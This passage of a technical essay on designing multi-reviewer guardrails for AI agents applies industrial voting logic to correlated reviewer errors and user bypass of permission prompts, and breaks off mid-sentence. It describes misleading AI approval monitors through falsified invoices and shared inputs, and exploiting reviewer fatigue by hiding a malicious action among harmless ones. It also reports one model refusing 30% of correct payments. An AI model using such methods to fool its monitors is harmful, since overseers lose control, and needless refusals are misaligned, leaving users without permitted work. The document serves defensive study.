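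The average gives the wrong decision both times, while the middle value gives the right one. Tripping on the middle value is the same as 2oo3 voting, because the middle of three readings reaches the limit exactly when at least two of them do. According to *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors*, many plants use the middle value to control the process and 2oo3 voting to trip it. The paper argues against using the same three sensors for both, because a safety function that protects against a control failure must not fail from the same causes.

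An extreme score from a reviewer is harder to dismiss than an extreme pressure reading, because that reviewer may be the only one to have noticed a password in an upload. Suppose one reviewer's evidence is 1,000 to 1 for a hazard, and the other two each have evidence of 3 to 1 against. Two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting would allow the action. Multiplying the evidence gives 1,000 ÷ 9, or about 111 to 1 for a hazard, which meets the 10-to-1 requirement for blocking. Multiplication is valid only if the scores are calibrated and each reviewer's evidence is independent.

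Averaging risk scores can also make a guardrail stricter than its designers expect. With a blocking threshold of 0.001, a score of 0.003 from one of three reviewers blocks an action even if the other two give it zero. At such a low threshold, averaging behaves much like 1oo3 voting, in which any one of the three reviewers can block an action.

A team can also treat disagreement as a separate outcome. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) studies groups of language models that give no answer when too few of them agree. A guardrail could likewise follow three reviewers when they all agree and ask the user when they don't. With the same error rates as before, it would allow 0.1% of hazards without asking and wrongly block about 0.01% of harmless actions. But it would ask the user about roughly 14% of harmless actions, which is some 1,400 questions a day for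 the example team.

### Vetoes for particular hazards

Majority voting makes sense only when all the checks look for the same hazard. If one check looks for leaked passwords and two others look for destructive deletions, the deletion checks could outvote a correct password warning.

NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation* describes a system that counts votes separately for each quantity it measures, such as pressure or coolant flow. Four channels monitor each quantity, and the reactor shuts down when two of them signal a problem with it, even if every other quantity is normal. A high-pressure signal from one channel and a low-flow signal from another would not be enough.

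*MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail for systems with one or more agents, applies a veto throughout. Its checks can block an event, ask the user to confirm it, allow it with feedback to the agent, or allow it without feedback. When checks disagree, the most restrictive outcome applies. This rule is predictable and doesn't need another model to settle disagreements.

False blocks accumulate under such a rule. Ten checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions would block 3.9% in total if their errors were independent. Vetoes therefore suit narrow checks with very few false blocks, such as a fixed rule against deleting the production database. Adding a veto with a 0.1% false-block rate to the 2oo3 reviewers would raise their combined rate only from 0.725% to 0.82%. If that check missed 5% of the hazards it was built for, and its errors were independent of the reviewers', the combined miss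 rate for those hazards would fall from 2.8% to 0.14%.

### When one channel is out of service

When a channel stops working, the voting rule changes in a way that depends on how the system counts the missing vote. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that when one unit in a 2oo3 system fails, the remaining two act as 1oo2 if the failed unit permanently votes to trip, and as 2oo2 if it can never vote to trip. The same happens with three reviewers when one times out.

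| State of the third reviewer | Rule in effect | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.725% |
| Missing, counted as a vote to allow | 2oo2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| Missing, counted as a vote to block | 1oo2 | 1% | 9.75% |

Software that blocks an action only after two votes to block will treat a timeout as a vote to allow. During an outage, its miss rate would rise almost sevenfold without any visible error.

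Nuclear operators have written rules for voting when a channel fails. In the shutdown system that the NRC describes, two of four channels must normally agree to shut down the reactor (2oo4). If one channel fails, operators have an hour either to bypass it, which leaves 2oo3, or to set it permanently to trip, which leaves 1oo3. The NRC prefers the bypass because under 1oo3 a single further fault could shut the reactor down needlessly. However, plants that haven't shown that their channels are independent enough must repair the failed channel or set it to trip within 48 hours. A shared fault that disabled two of the remaining three channels would defeat 2oo3 but not 1oo3.

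If two channels fail, operators bypass one and set the other to trip, so either of the two remaining channels can trigger a shutdown (1oo2). If operators bypassed both failed channels, a shutdown would require both remaining channels to trip (2oo2), and one more failure could prevent it. An interlock stops operators from bypassing two channels for the same measurement.

The rules for Westinghouse reactors required a shutdown when two of four channels failed. Andrachek, Andre and colleagues (2011), in *Justification for a Technical Specification Action for Two Inoperable RTS or ESFAS*, argued that the shutdown was unnecessary because the remaining two channels could still trip the reactor. They calculated that running for 24 hours with two channels out would add acceptably little risk.

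The way a plant carries out a repair can matter more than the voting rule. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a 1oo2 pair in which a repair takes a month. Hidden failures alone give a PFDavg of about 0.000026. Switching off both channels during repairs while the plant keeps running adds 0.00146, about 57 times as much. Leaving the working channel on adds only about 0.000007. (Their table gives 0.000037, but the calculation omits the probability that a channel needs repair in the first place.)

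A guardrail can often replace a missing reviewer within seconds by retrying or calling another model. If neither works, the example team could choose a fallback for each group of actions. Its 2oo3 rule covers the shared but recoverable actions, which have a 10% miss-rate limit. A 1oo2 fallback would meet that limit, but 2oo2 would exceed it. During a one-hour outage in an eight-hour day, 1oo2 would cause about four false blocks among these actions.

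Houtermans (2026), in *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety*, advises engineers to specify such fallbacks in advance, limit how long they last and test them by injecting faults. His sample code, which uses three sensors to protect a machine from overspeed, shows why testing is necessary. When one sensor fails, the code reports that 1oo2 is active but still requires two votes to trip, so the rule is 2oo2. It also starts a 24-hour limit on running with a failed sensor but never cancels it when the sensor recovers, so a momentary glitch would shut the machine down a day later.

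## When several checks fail together

The voting results above depend on the checks making independent errors. If a tank's three pressure sensors share a blocked pipe connection or a manufacturing defect, that single fault can disable all three. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines *common-cause failures* as multiple failures with a shared cause and warns that they can cancel the benefit of redundancy.

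### The beta factor

Engineers usually model these failures with the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that strike every channel in the group at once. Take the earlier channel, with 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year and a yearly test. If β is 5%, 0.001 of those failures a year are shared and 0.019 affect only that channel. A 1oo2 pair then has

PFDavg = βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3 = 0.0005 + 0.00012 = 0.00062

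The shared term is 5% of the single channel's PFDavg of 0.01, or 0.0005. This is almost four times the 0.00013 the pair would have if all failures were independent.

The same split applies to spurious trips. This table uses the earlier rate of 0.05 safe failures a year per channel and assumes that β is 5% for spurious trips too.

| Arrangement | PFDavg, independent | PFDavg, β = 5% | Spurious trips per year, independent | Spurious trips per year, β = 5% |
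|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.00062 | 0.10 | 0.0975 |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.0195 | 0.000014 | 0.0025 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.00086 | 0.000041 | 0.0025 |

Under 2oo3, shared failures make spurious trips about 60 times as frequent, one in 400 years instead of one in 24,000. That is still well within the tank's limit of 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years. Where one channel alone can cause the error, as with spurious trips under 1oo2, shared failures slightly lower the error rate because two channels that fail together cause one trip instead of two.

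Extra sensors barely reduce the shared term. A third sensor under 1oo3 would cut the independent term of PFDavg to about 0.000002 but leave the shared term at 0.0005. The plant can lower the shared term only by testing more often, buying more reliable sensors or removing the shared cause, for example by giving each sensor its own pipe connection.

The result therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, reports that many plants use 1% to 5% for approved devices in well-engineered installations, and that the true value can be much higher elsewhere. The 61508 Association uses 10% for transmitters in its worked example, and shared failures then make up over 90% of the PFDavg of a 2oo3 group. The example also multiplies β by 1.5 for 2oo3, presumably because the trip fails if any two of the three sensors fail together. This raises the group's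 PFDavg from 0.000236 to 0.000344.

### One set of sensors for control and protection

A shared fault can also create the hazard that the trip is supposed to stop, so *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* argues against using the same three sensors for both control and a 2oo3 trip.

Suppose the controller and the trip share the tank's three sensors, and a common fault leaves all three stuck at a normal reading 0.001 times a year. When the pressure rises, the controller doesn't correct it and the trip doesn't activate. Only the relief valve remains, and it fails one time in 100. If every such fault leads to dangerous pressure, the tank ruptures 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year from this cause alone, which uses up the company's entire tolerance. With separate sensors, the trip would still work on about 99.9% of these occasions.

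The trip's PFDavg does not account for this, because the formula assumes that demands are independent of the state of the sensors. An agent and its reviewer can have the same problem. If an out-of-date list shows a branch as merged, the agent may propose deleting it, and a reviewer that consults the same list will agree.

### What reviewers have in common

Reviewers can fail together if they share a base model, which may misread "clean up the PR" the same way every time. They can also share a prompt whose policy omits a hazard, or rely on the same incorrect evidence.

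Several studies have measured how often language models err together, though mostly when judging text rather than agents' actions. *Effective votes* express the result as the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes among nine judges from seven model families, on tasks about what one can infer from a sentence. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) increased the panel to 32 judges and still found only about two.

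It is unclear how much mixing vendors helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

A panel with few effective votes can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did with 21 judges and 2.6 effective votes. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

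Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta factor to AI auditors. They calculate that two effective votes among nine judges would correspond to a β of up to about 46% if each judge missed 10% of faults. For diverse programmable electronics, they cite a range of roughly 0.5% to 5% from IEC 61508. They call the comparison indicative because the judges were grading text, not auditing.

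Reviewers can also influence each other. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) showed six small models a mistaken opinion from another reviewer. One of them, Mistral-7B, then rated harmless content 5.5 to 7.1 points more harmful on a ten-point scale. Two of the models barely reacted or moved the other way on most test sets. A team can avoid the problem by collecting every vote before any reviewer sees another's.

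### A floor under any majority vote

A simple model shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of hazards, as in the earlier examples, but half of those misses have a cause that makes every reviewer miss the same hazard. All of them then err together with probability q = 5%. On the remaining 95% of hazards, each reviewer misses independently with probability r = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 5.3%. For a majority of three,

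miss rate = q + (1 − q)(3r² − 2r³) = 5% + 0.8% = 5.8%

| Rule | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 2oo2 | 19% | 14.7% |
| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 3oo5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Adding reviewers brings the majority's miss rate closer to 5% but never below it. The example team had chosen 1oo2 for irreversible actions because it just met the team's 1% limit on missed hazards. With these shared errors, 1oo2 misses more than five times as many hazards as that limit allows, and adding more similar reviewers would not fix this. Likewise, if more than 0.3% of harmless calls mislead every reviewer at once, no voting rule can keep false blocks within the 0.3% limit.

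Adding one different reviewer may reduce missed hazards more than adding many similar ones. If two reviewers each miss 10% of hazards and their errors are independent, together they miss 1% under 1oo2. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a panel of any size does worse than this pair if shared causes make all its members miss the same hazards and these exceed 1% of the total. Full independence is an ideal, though, because some cases are hard for every reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

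A shared cause may make errors more likely without making them certain. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how often the majority of nine voters is wrong when each voter is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If a shared cause raises each voter's error rate to 80% in one case in ten, the majority is wrong in 11.57%.

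Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. In that second scenario, a unanimous verdict is wrong 10% of the time. This rises to 24% if the shared cause raises each voter's error rate to 90%. A guardrail that asks the user only when its reviewers disagree would never ask about these errors.

The floor has an exception. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority of enough voters still reaches the right answer if no shared cause makes them more likely to be wrong than right. A large panel can therefore overcome a cause that raises every reviewer's miss rate from 5% to 40%. If the cause raises it to 60%, each added pair of reviewers makes the panel more likely to miss.

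For this reason, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes, two panels of reviewers with the same average correlation can have different floors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. The 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that pairwise correlations can badly understate joint failures.

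A team can measure joint failures directly by sending each seeded hazard to every reviewer and scoring the final vote. To support a 1% limit, the combined guardrail must catch 299 independent hazards in a row, as a single reviewer would have to.

### Twelve reviewers and three records

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) measures which reviewers an attacker can mislead together. In the test, an agent proposes to pay a supplier, and twelve small models from four model families review the payment. In each family, one model reads the invoice email, one reads the company's record of the supplier, and one reads the supplier's web portal. Each source contains enough to tell whether the account and amount are correct.

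Zanolini tried to mislead the reviewers both into approving frauds and into blocking correct payments. A first study produced a hypothesis about which reviewers fail together, and a second tested it on 6,560 new cases, with success criteria fixed in advance.

Missed hazards spread differently from false blocks. Only a falsified source reliably misled reviewers into approving a fraud, and it misled only the reviewers that read it. This held for 99.9% of the fraud cases. Using different model families gave no protection, since all four reviewers that read a falsified source could fail together.

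Whether an attempt misled a reviewer into wrongly blocking a payment depended on how susceptible the reviewer's model was. The largest groups that failed together had eight to ten reviewers and included readers of all three sources. The Ministral reviewers wrongly blocked at least half of the targeted payments in all 38 attempts aimed at one or two model families, and the Llama reviewers did so in nine. Removing one input that all twelve reviewers shared brought these errors back close to their normal level.

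This difference explains why counting votes works badly here. Four reviewers may wrongly approve a fraud, so a simple count has to require at least five approvals. But when eight to ten reviewers wrongly block a correct payment, only two to four are left to approve it. Zanolini's alternative allows a payment if the reviewers that approve it have read at least two different sources. The table shows results for attacks that were not used to tune the rules.

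| Rule for allowing a payment | Correct payments blocked | Frauds allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Votes weighted by each reviewer's past accuracy | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 33.2% | 0.1% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 57.1% | 0% |
| All 12 approve | 99.3% | 0% |

The weighted vote was the best of the counting rules. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two rows are 0.3% to 1.8% and 3.7% to 11.2%, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the correct payments were under attack, so the 0.9% figure doesn't predict how often the rule would block ordinary payments.

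The two-source rule allows a fraud if one source is false and a single reader of another source makes a mistake. A stricter version, which requires two approvals even after any one source is excluded, allowed no frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

Zanolini also tested larger models, without fixing the criteria in advance. Whether reviewers wrongly approved fraud again depended on the source. Almost every attempt to make Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon block correct payments failed, so for these models counting sources had no measurable advantage over requiring two approvals out of three. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much more susceptible. With one DeepSeek reviewer for each of the three sources, even the best rules blocked 34.5% of correct payments. Counting sources helps most when attackers can mislead some, but not all, of the reviewers into blocking.

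A model could resist attacks and still be too cautious. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when one source appeared tampered with, while the other three models refused none. The two-source rule can still allow a payment when only one source looks suspicious.

### The worst case and the rule engine

Zanolini had also predicted that no attack would leave all the remaining approvals dependent on one source, but one attack did. It misled ten of the twelve reviewers into blocking correct payments, and the two that still approved them had both read the invoice.

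No voting rule can handle this case correctly, because a false invoice can produce the same two approvals as a correct payment under attack. If the guardrail allows payments on those two approvals, it can let a fraud through. If it refuses them, the attack succeeds in blocking correct payments. Zanolini reported this outcome as a negative result, as promised in advance.

Adding a *rule engine* solved the problem for the attacks in the study. This is ordinary software that compares the payment's fields with the company's record of the supplier. It doesn't interpret text, so persuasive wording can't affect its result. In the case that had failed, the engine supplied an approval from a second source. With the engine, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

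The engine can still be wrong if its record is false. If an attacker could falsify one record and mislead every model, the system would need three engines, each using an independent record, so that two would still approve a correct payment. Zanolini concedes that if every source were a structured record, such engines alone would be enough. But the invoice is an email and the portal is a web page, so models are still needed to read them.

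### Why more voters may add no protection

He and Yu (2026) make the general argument for counting sources in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*. An *epistemic fault domain* is their term for the set of reviewers that a single upstream fault can reach. They ask how few faults could reach enough reviewers to get an action approved.

In one example, an agent plans to delete a copy of a database, and the monitoring service reports no active queries when there are three. If every reviewer relies on that service, the smallest number of faults that can mislead them all is one, however many reviewers there are.

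Adding reviewers with better sources may not help. Suppose two approvals are enough, and the first two reviewers rely on the same faulty service. A third reviewer with an accurate source can object, but the first two approvals still suffice. Adding a fourth reviewer without requiring more approvals makes the check more lenient, because blocking an action then takes three objections out of four (3oo4) instead of two out of three (2oo3). The team has to require more approvals or give some of the existing reviewers a different source.

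The proof that this number is a lower limit on the faults needed for an unsafe approval has three assumptions:

- Approving an unsafe action always counts as an error.
- Every wrong approval comes from a fault on the team's list, which includes each reviewer's own mistakes.
- The team's map of which faults can reach which reviewers leaves out no connection.

The third is probably the hardest to satisfy. Two reviewers that use separate services can appear to have independent evidence even though both services query the same database. He and Yu recommend treating unknown connections as shared. The argument concerns what a fault could do, not what it will do, since a reviewer may notice that its source looks wrong. It also doesn't address false blocks.

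He and Yu's results come from simulations, not tests with real models. When they simulated a fault in shared evidence, two-out-of-three voting approved 97.3% of unsafe actions with one model and 96.8% with three different models. With separate sources, it approved 6.7%. These figures mainly confirm that the simulation follows the theory, because He and Yu programmed how faults spread. Zanolini's experiments are better evidence that real models' failures depend on the sources they use, at least when they approve payments.

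### Actions without independent records

Payments suit source counting because several records contain the same facts. Zanolini expects the approach to work for refunds, purchasing, changes to bank details and access grants, but hasn't tested it on them. It is less likely to work for judgement calls, where competent reviewers may disagree, or where only one source contains the facts.

Coding agents' work raises both kinds of question. To find out whether deleting a branch would lose work, one reviewer could check the repository and another could check a backup. But the only evidence of whether "clean up old branches" covered the shared server may be the user's messages, so ten reviewers reading them would all rely on the same source.

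Independent records also can't show that an action should happen. A payment may match the invoice, the supplier record and the portal even though nobody authorised the purchase. Zanolini suggests that reviewers could also check records of intent, such as purchase orders, but this is untested. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is often asking the user directly, which adds new evidence but interrupts them.

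## How false blocks lead people to bypass protection

Asking the user a question adds evidence only if the user reads it, and each unnecessary question gives users a reason to stop reading them or turn them off. Once they do either, the guardrail's measured miss rate no longer describes how well it protects them. Factory workers have long bypassed machine guards too, and German accident insurers have tried to estimate how often.

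### Defeated guards on German machines

Many machine guards are doors or covers with an *interlock*, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens them. Workers can bypass an interlock by bridging the switch or removing it. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed safety experts about how common this was and examined about 200 machines in detail.

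The full German report, available from the insurers' umbrella body DGUV, gives the results. The 940 respondents estimated that workers had defeated just under 37% of protective devices, either permanently or temporarily. Company safety specialists put the figure at just under a third. These are opinions, not counts, because inspecting some 133,000 metalworking firms would have been impractical. (The English press release from DGUV says 37% of machines, which is a different quantity, since one machine can have several devices.)

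When the researchers asked why people tampered with machines, 43% of the answers concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform or higher output. Most of the tampered machines were recently built, so old equipment wasn't the explanation.

A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of all machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This doesn't show a fall from 37%, because the later survey asked about machines instead of devices and covered many more industries. In wood and metal processing alone, the estimate was 39.6%.

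Respondents most often linked defeating safeguards to fault-finding (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In these jobs a worker often needs to watch the machine move at close range, and an interlocked door prevents that. Light barriers and similar devices obstruct the work less, and 14.9% of respondents said workers often or permanently defeated them, compared with 45.4% for movable guards.

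An interlock that stops a machine while a worker is setting it up is working as designed, not tripping because of a fault. To the worker, it still resembles a false block because it stops a job the employer wants done. The resemblance is imperfect because reaching into a moving machine is dangerous, and a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypassed safeguard.

Standards at first concentrated on making interlocks hard to defeat. The European standard EN 1088 required that they not be easy to defeat by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw, key or coin. Its successor, ISO 14119, requires designers to consider every phase of a machine's life and to prevent defeat in set-up mode as well as automatic mode, according to *Protection against manipulation*, a guide from the safety-device maker Pilz.

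Manufacturers and operators must now also prevent incentives to defeat safeguards. The reason, according to Hofmann (2022) in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, is that people experience protection as harassment if it doesn't suit the way they operate the machine. A manufacturer could provide a set-up mode in which the machine moves slowly with the door open, so the worker doesn't need to bridge the door switch.

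Just over half of the respondents to the later survey knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage people to defeat safeguards, but managers may also tolerate it because their machines are hard to use with the guards in place.

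### The inhibited alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well blowout exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the crew routinely "inhibited" certain gas detectors. An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound the alarm. The chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers didn't want false alarms to wake people "at three o'clock in the morning" (Claims Journal, 2010).

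*Critical Alarms*, an article on the shipping website gCaptain, disputes some early accounts implying that the rig had no working gas alarm. It says that inhibiting an alarm removed only the automatic response, and that the alarm still sounded for the two people on watch on the bridge. The Coast Guard's account partly supports this, since several gas alarms reached the bridge. But the crew did not then sound the general alarm, although their procedures required it, and nobody shut down the engines, which may have ignited some of the gas.

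Inhibiting the detectors had therefore replaced an automatic alarm with one that depended on a person, who didn't act. An automatic alarm may not have saved lives, though, because colleagues had last seen the 11 victims on or near the drill floor, where the first explosion occurred, or in the nearby mud pits.

The crew had also bypassed a system that cut electrical power if the ventilation safeguards failed. The chief electrician had heard that the system had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran that way. The Coast Guard doesn't attribute this second bypass to false trips, but the case shows how a bypass without an end date can become normal practice.

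### Compliance and reliance

After repeated false alarms, people respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Psychologists also distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is trusting that all is well when no alarm sounds. A simple prediction is that false alarms reduce only compliance and missed hazards reduce only reliance.

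Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, the technical report behind a 2007 journal article. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge went outside its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an automatic aid that announced these failures, and they knew in advance whether the aid made mistakes and what kind.

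| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Failures the aid missed | Average response to a failure that the aid announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no announcement) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they seem to have checked the gauge before answering. Misses had no measurable effect on compliance.

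False alarms also reduced reliance on the aid. Even when the aid was silent, students who had received false alarms tracked the target less accurately than those with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and come to regard the whole aid as unreliable.

The experiment was small and artificial. The students also couldn't switch the aid off, so their slower responses are evidence that they distrusted it, but not that they would have bypassed it. Other results are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers ignored both the more and the less reliable warning sounds, and cites simulator studies in which compliance hardly varied with the number of false alarms.

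For an agent guardrail, compliance means leaving a block in place, and reliance means leaving the agent unwatched while nothing is blocked. The alarms that slowed the students down were false 44% of the time. As calculated earlier, about 98% of a reviewer's blocks would be false with one hazard in 10,000 calls. If agent users react the same way, they have more reason than the students to doubt each block, though they would also see far fewer.

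### How agent users avoid the prompts

Most evidence about agent users comes from manual approval prompts. When the action is harmless, such a prompt works like a short false block.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to conclude this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 concerned a hazard. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence.

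By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that allows shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow, but Anthropic says that 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command and another 43% have one that allows any command run by an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule, so the share of active users with a very broad rule is either about 48% or about 24%.

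A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, in which Claude Code never asks for permission. Some of these sessions probably run in disposable containers where an accident would do little harm.

OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues describe a "sizable minority" of users who allow every command that begins with "python", and others who turn off the restrictions altogether. One user's settings always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with no checks.

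*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the two companies. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. They then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people were judging themselves.

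*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had bypassed review by turning on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does. The collection contains only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often bypassing leads to harm.

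### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic also measured how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because the software changed only the displayed text.

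The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's counts of the disagreements are enough to reconstruct the full table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore also harder for people to spot. Having these testers also check everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

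People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but testers who click quickly may also see more prompts and be over-represented late in the session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random or how many testers reached 50 prompts.

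The comparison has other limits. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, designed the study. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live system, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The study didn't count how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped.

Even so, the testers performed much worse than the reviewers in some models of human oversight. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every hazard at first and then tires after a set number of requests. Sending every action to a reviewer who tired after 25 requests let through 57% of dangerous actions. Sending only 64% of actions let through 42%, because the reviewer stayed alert for longer. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless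 ones. With a guardrail that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

The benefit of asking reviewers less often is a direct result of the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan says a study of real reviewers is still needed. Anthropic's 17% and 5% are a first indication of what the curve for real reviewers might look like, and they suggest it starts far below the simulated reviewer's 100%.

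### The effective miss rate

A guardrail can't stop a hazard while it is switched off. Let b be the share of hazardous actions that arise while the user is bypassing protection, and let m be the guardrail's miss rate when it is on. All the hazards in the bypassed share get through. Of the remaining 1 − b, the guardrail misses a share m, so

effective miss rate = b + (1 − b)m

A strict guardrail could cause so many false blocks that people often bypass it, while a milder one could miss more hazards but annoy people less.

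| Guardrail | Miss rate when on (m) | Hazards arising during bypass (b) | Effective miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 25% | 28.75% |
| Milder | 15% | 5% | 19.25% |

The milder guardrail stops more hazards overall, even though its own miss rate is three times as high. The strict one would do better if its bypass rate, b, were below 15%. At 25%, even a perfect guardrail would miss a quarter of all hazards, so a team in that position should reduce bypassing before improving the reviewer.

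A tight limit on missed hazards leaves little room for bypassing. The example team allowed a 1% miss rate for irreversible actions. If the guardrail already misses 1% of them, any bypassing puts the team over the limit.

Both values of b in the table are assumptions. The 25% matches the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but b is a share of hazardous actions, not of sessions. If bypassed sessions produce hazards at half the rate of other sessions, perhaps because people bypass protection mainly for safe work, b is 14%. The strict guardrail's effective miss rate is then 18.6%, slightly lower than the milder one's. If bypassed sessions produce hazards at twice the rate, b is 40% and the strict guardrail's effective miss rate is 43%.

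The formula also doesn't account for users overriding blocks. If users override a tenth of the strict guardrail's correct blocks, its effective miss rate rises from 28.75% to about 36%. Other layers, such as a sandbox, may still stop some of the hazards users let through, which would lower the real figure.

The main uncertainty is whether fewer false blocks lead to less bypassing. Nobody has published a curve that links the two for agent guardrails. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI concern people who were avoiding manual prompts, which interrupt them far more often than a reviewer does. Some people may also bypass protection out of habit, whatever its false-block rate. If b stayed at 25% under both guardrails, the strict one would miss 28.75% and the milder one 36.25%, so the strict one would be the better choice.

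A large team could measure the effect by randomly assigning groups different thresholds and recording how often each group bypasses the guardrail. To estimate b, the team could keep the reviewer running during bypassed sessions, recording its verdicts without blocking anything. If people then checked the verdicts and confirmed 10 hazards in bypassed sessions and 30 in protected ones, b would be about 25%, provided the reviewer detects the same share of hazards in both.

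### Controlled overrides

Some overrides are legitimate. A technician may have to disable a trip to test or repair it while the plant keeps running. Plants manage these overrides by requiring approval from someone with authority, recording them, limiting how long they last and providing another form of protection in the meantime.

The effective miss rate gives a basis for the time limit. With a test every six months, the tank's pressure trip had a PFDavg of 0.0057 against a target of 0.01. If dangerous pressure is equally likely at any time, the trip can be out of service for a share b of the year, where

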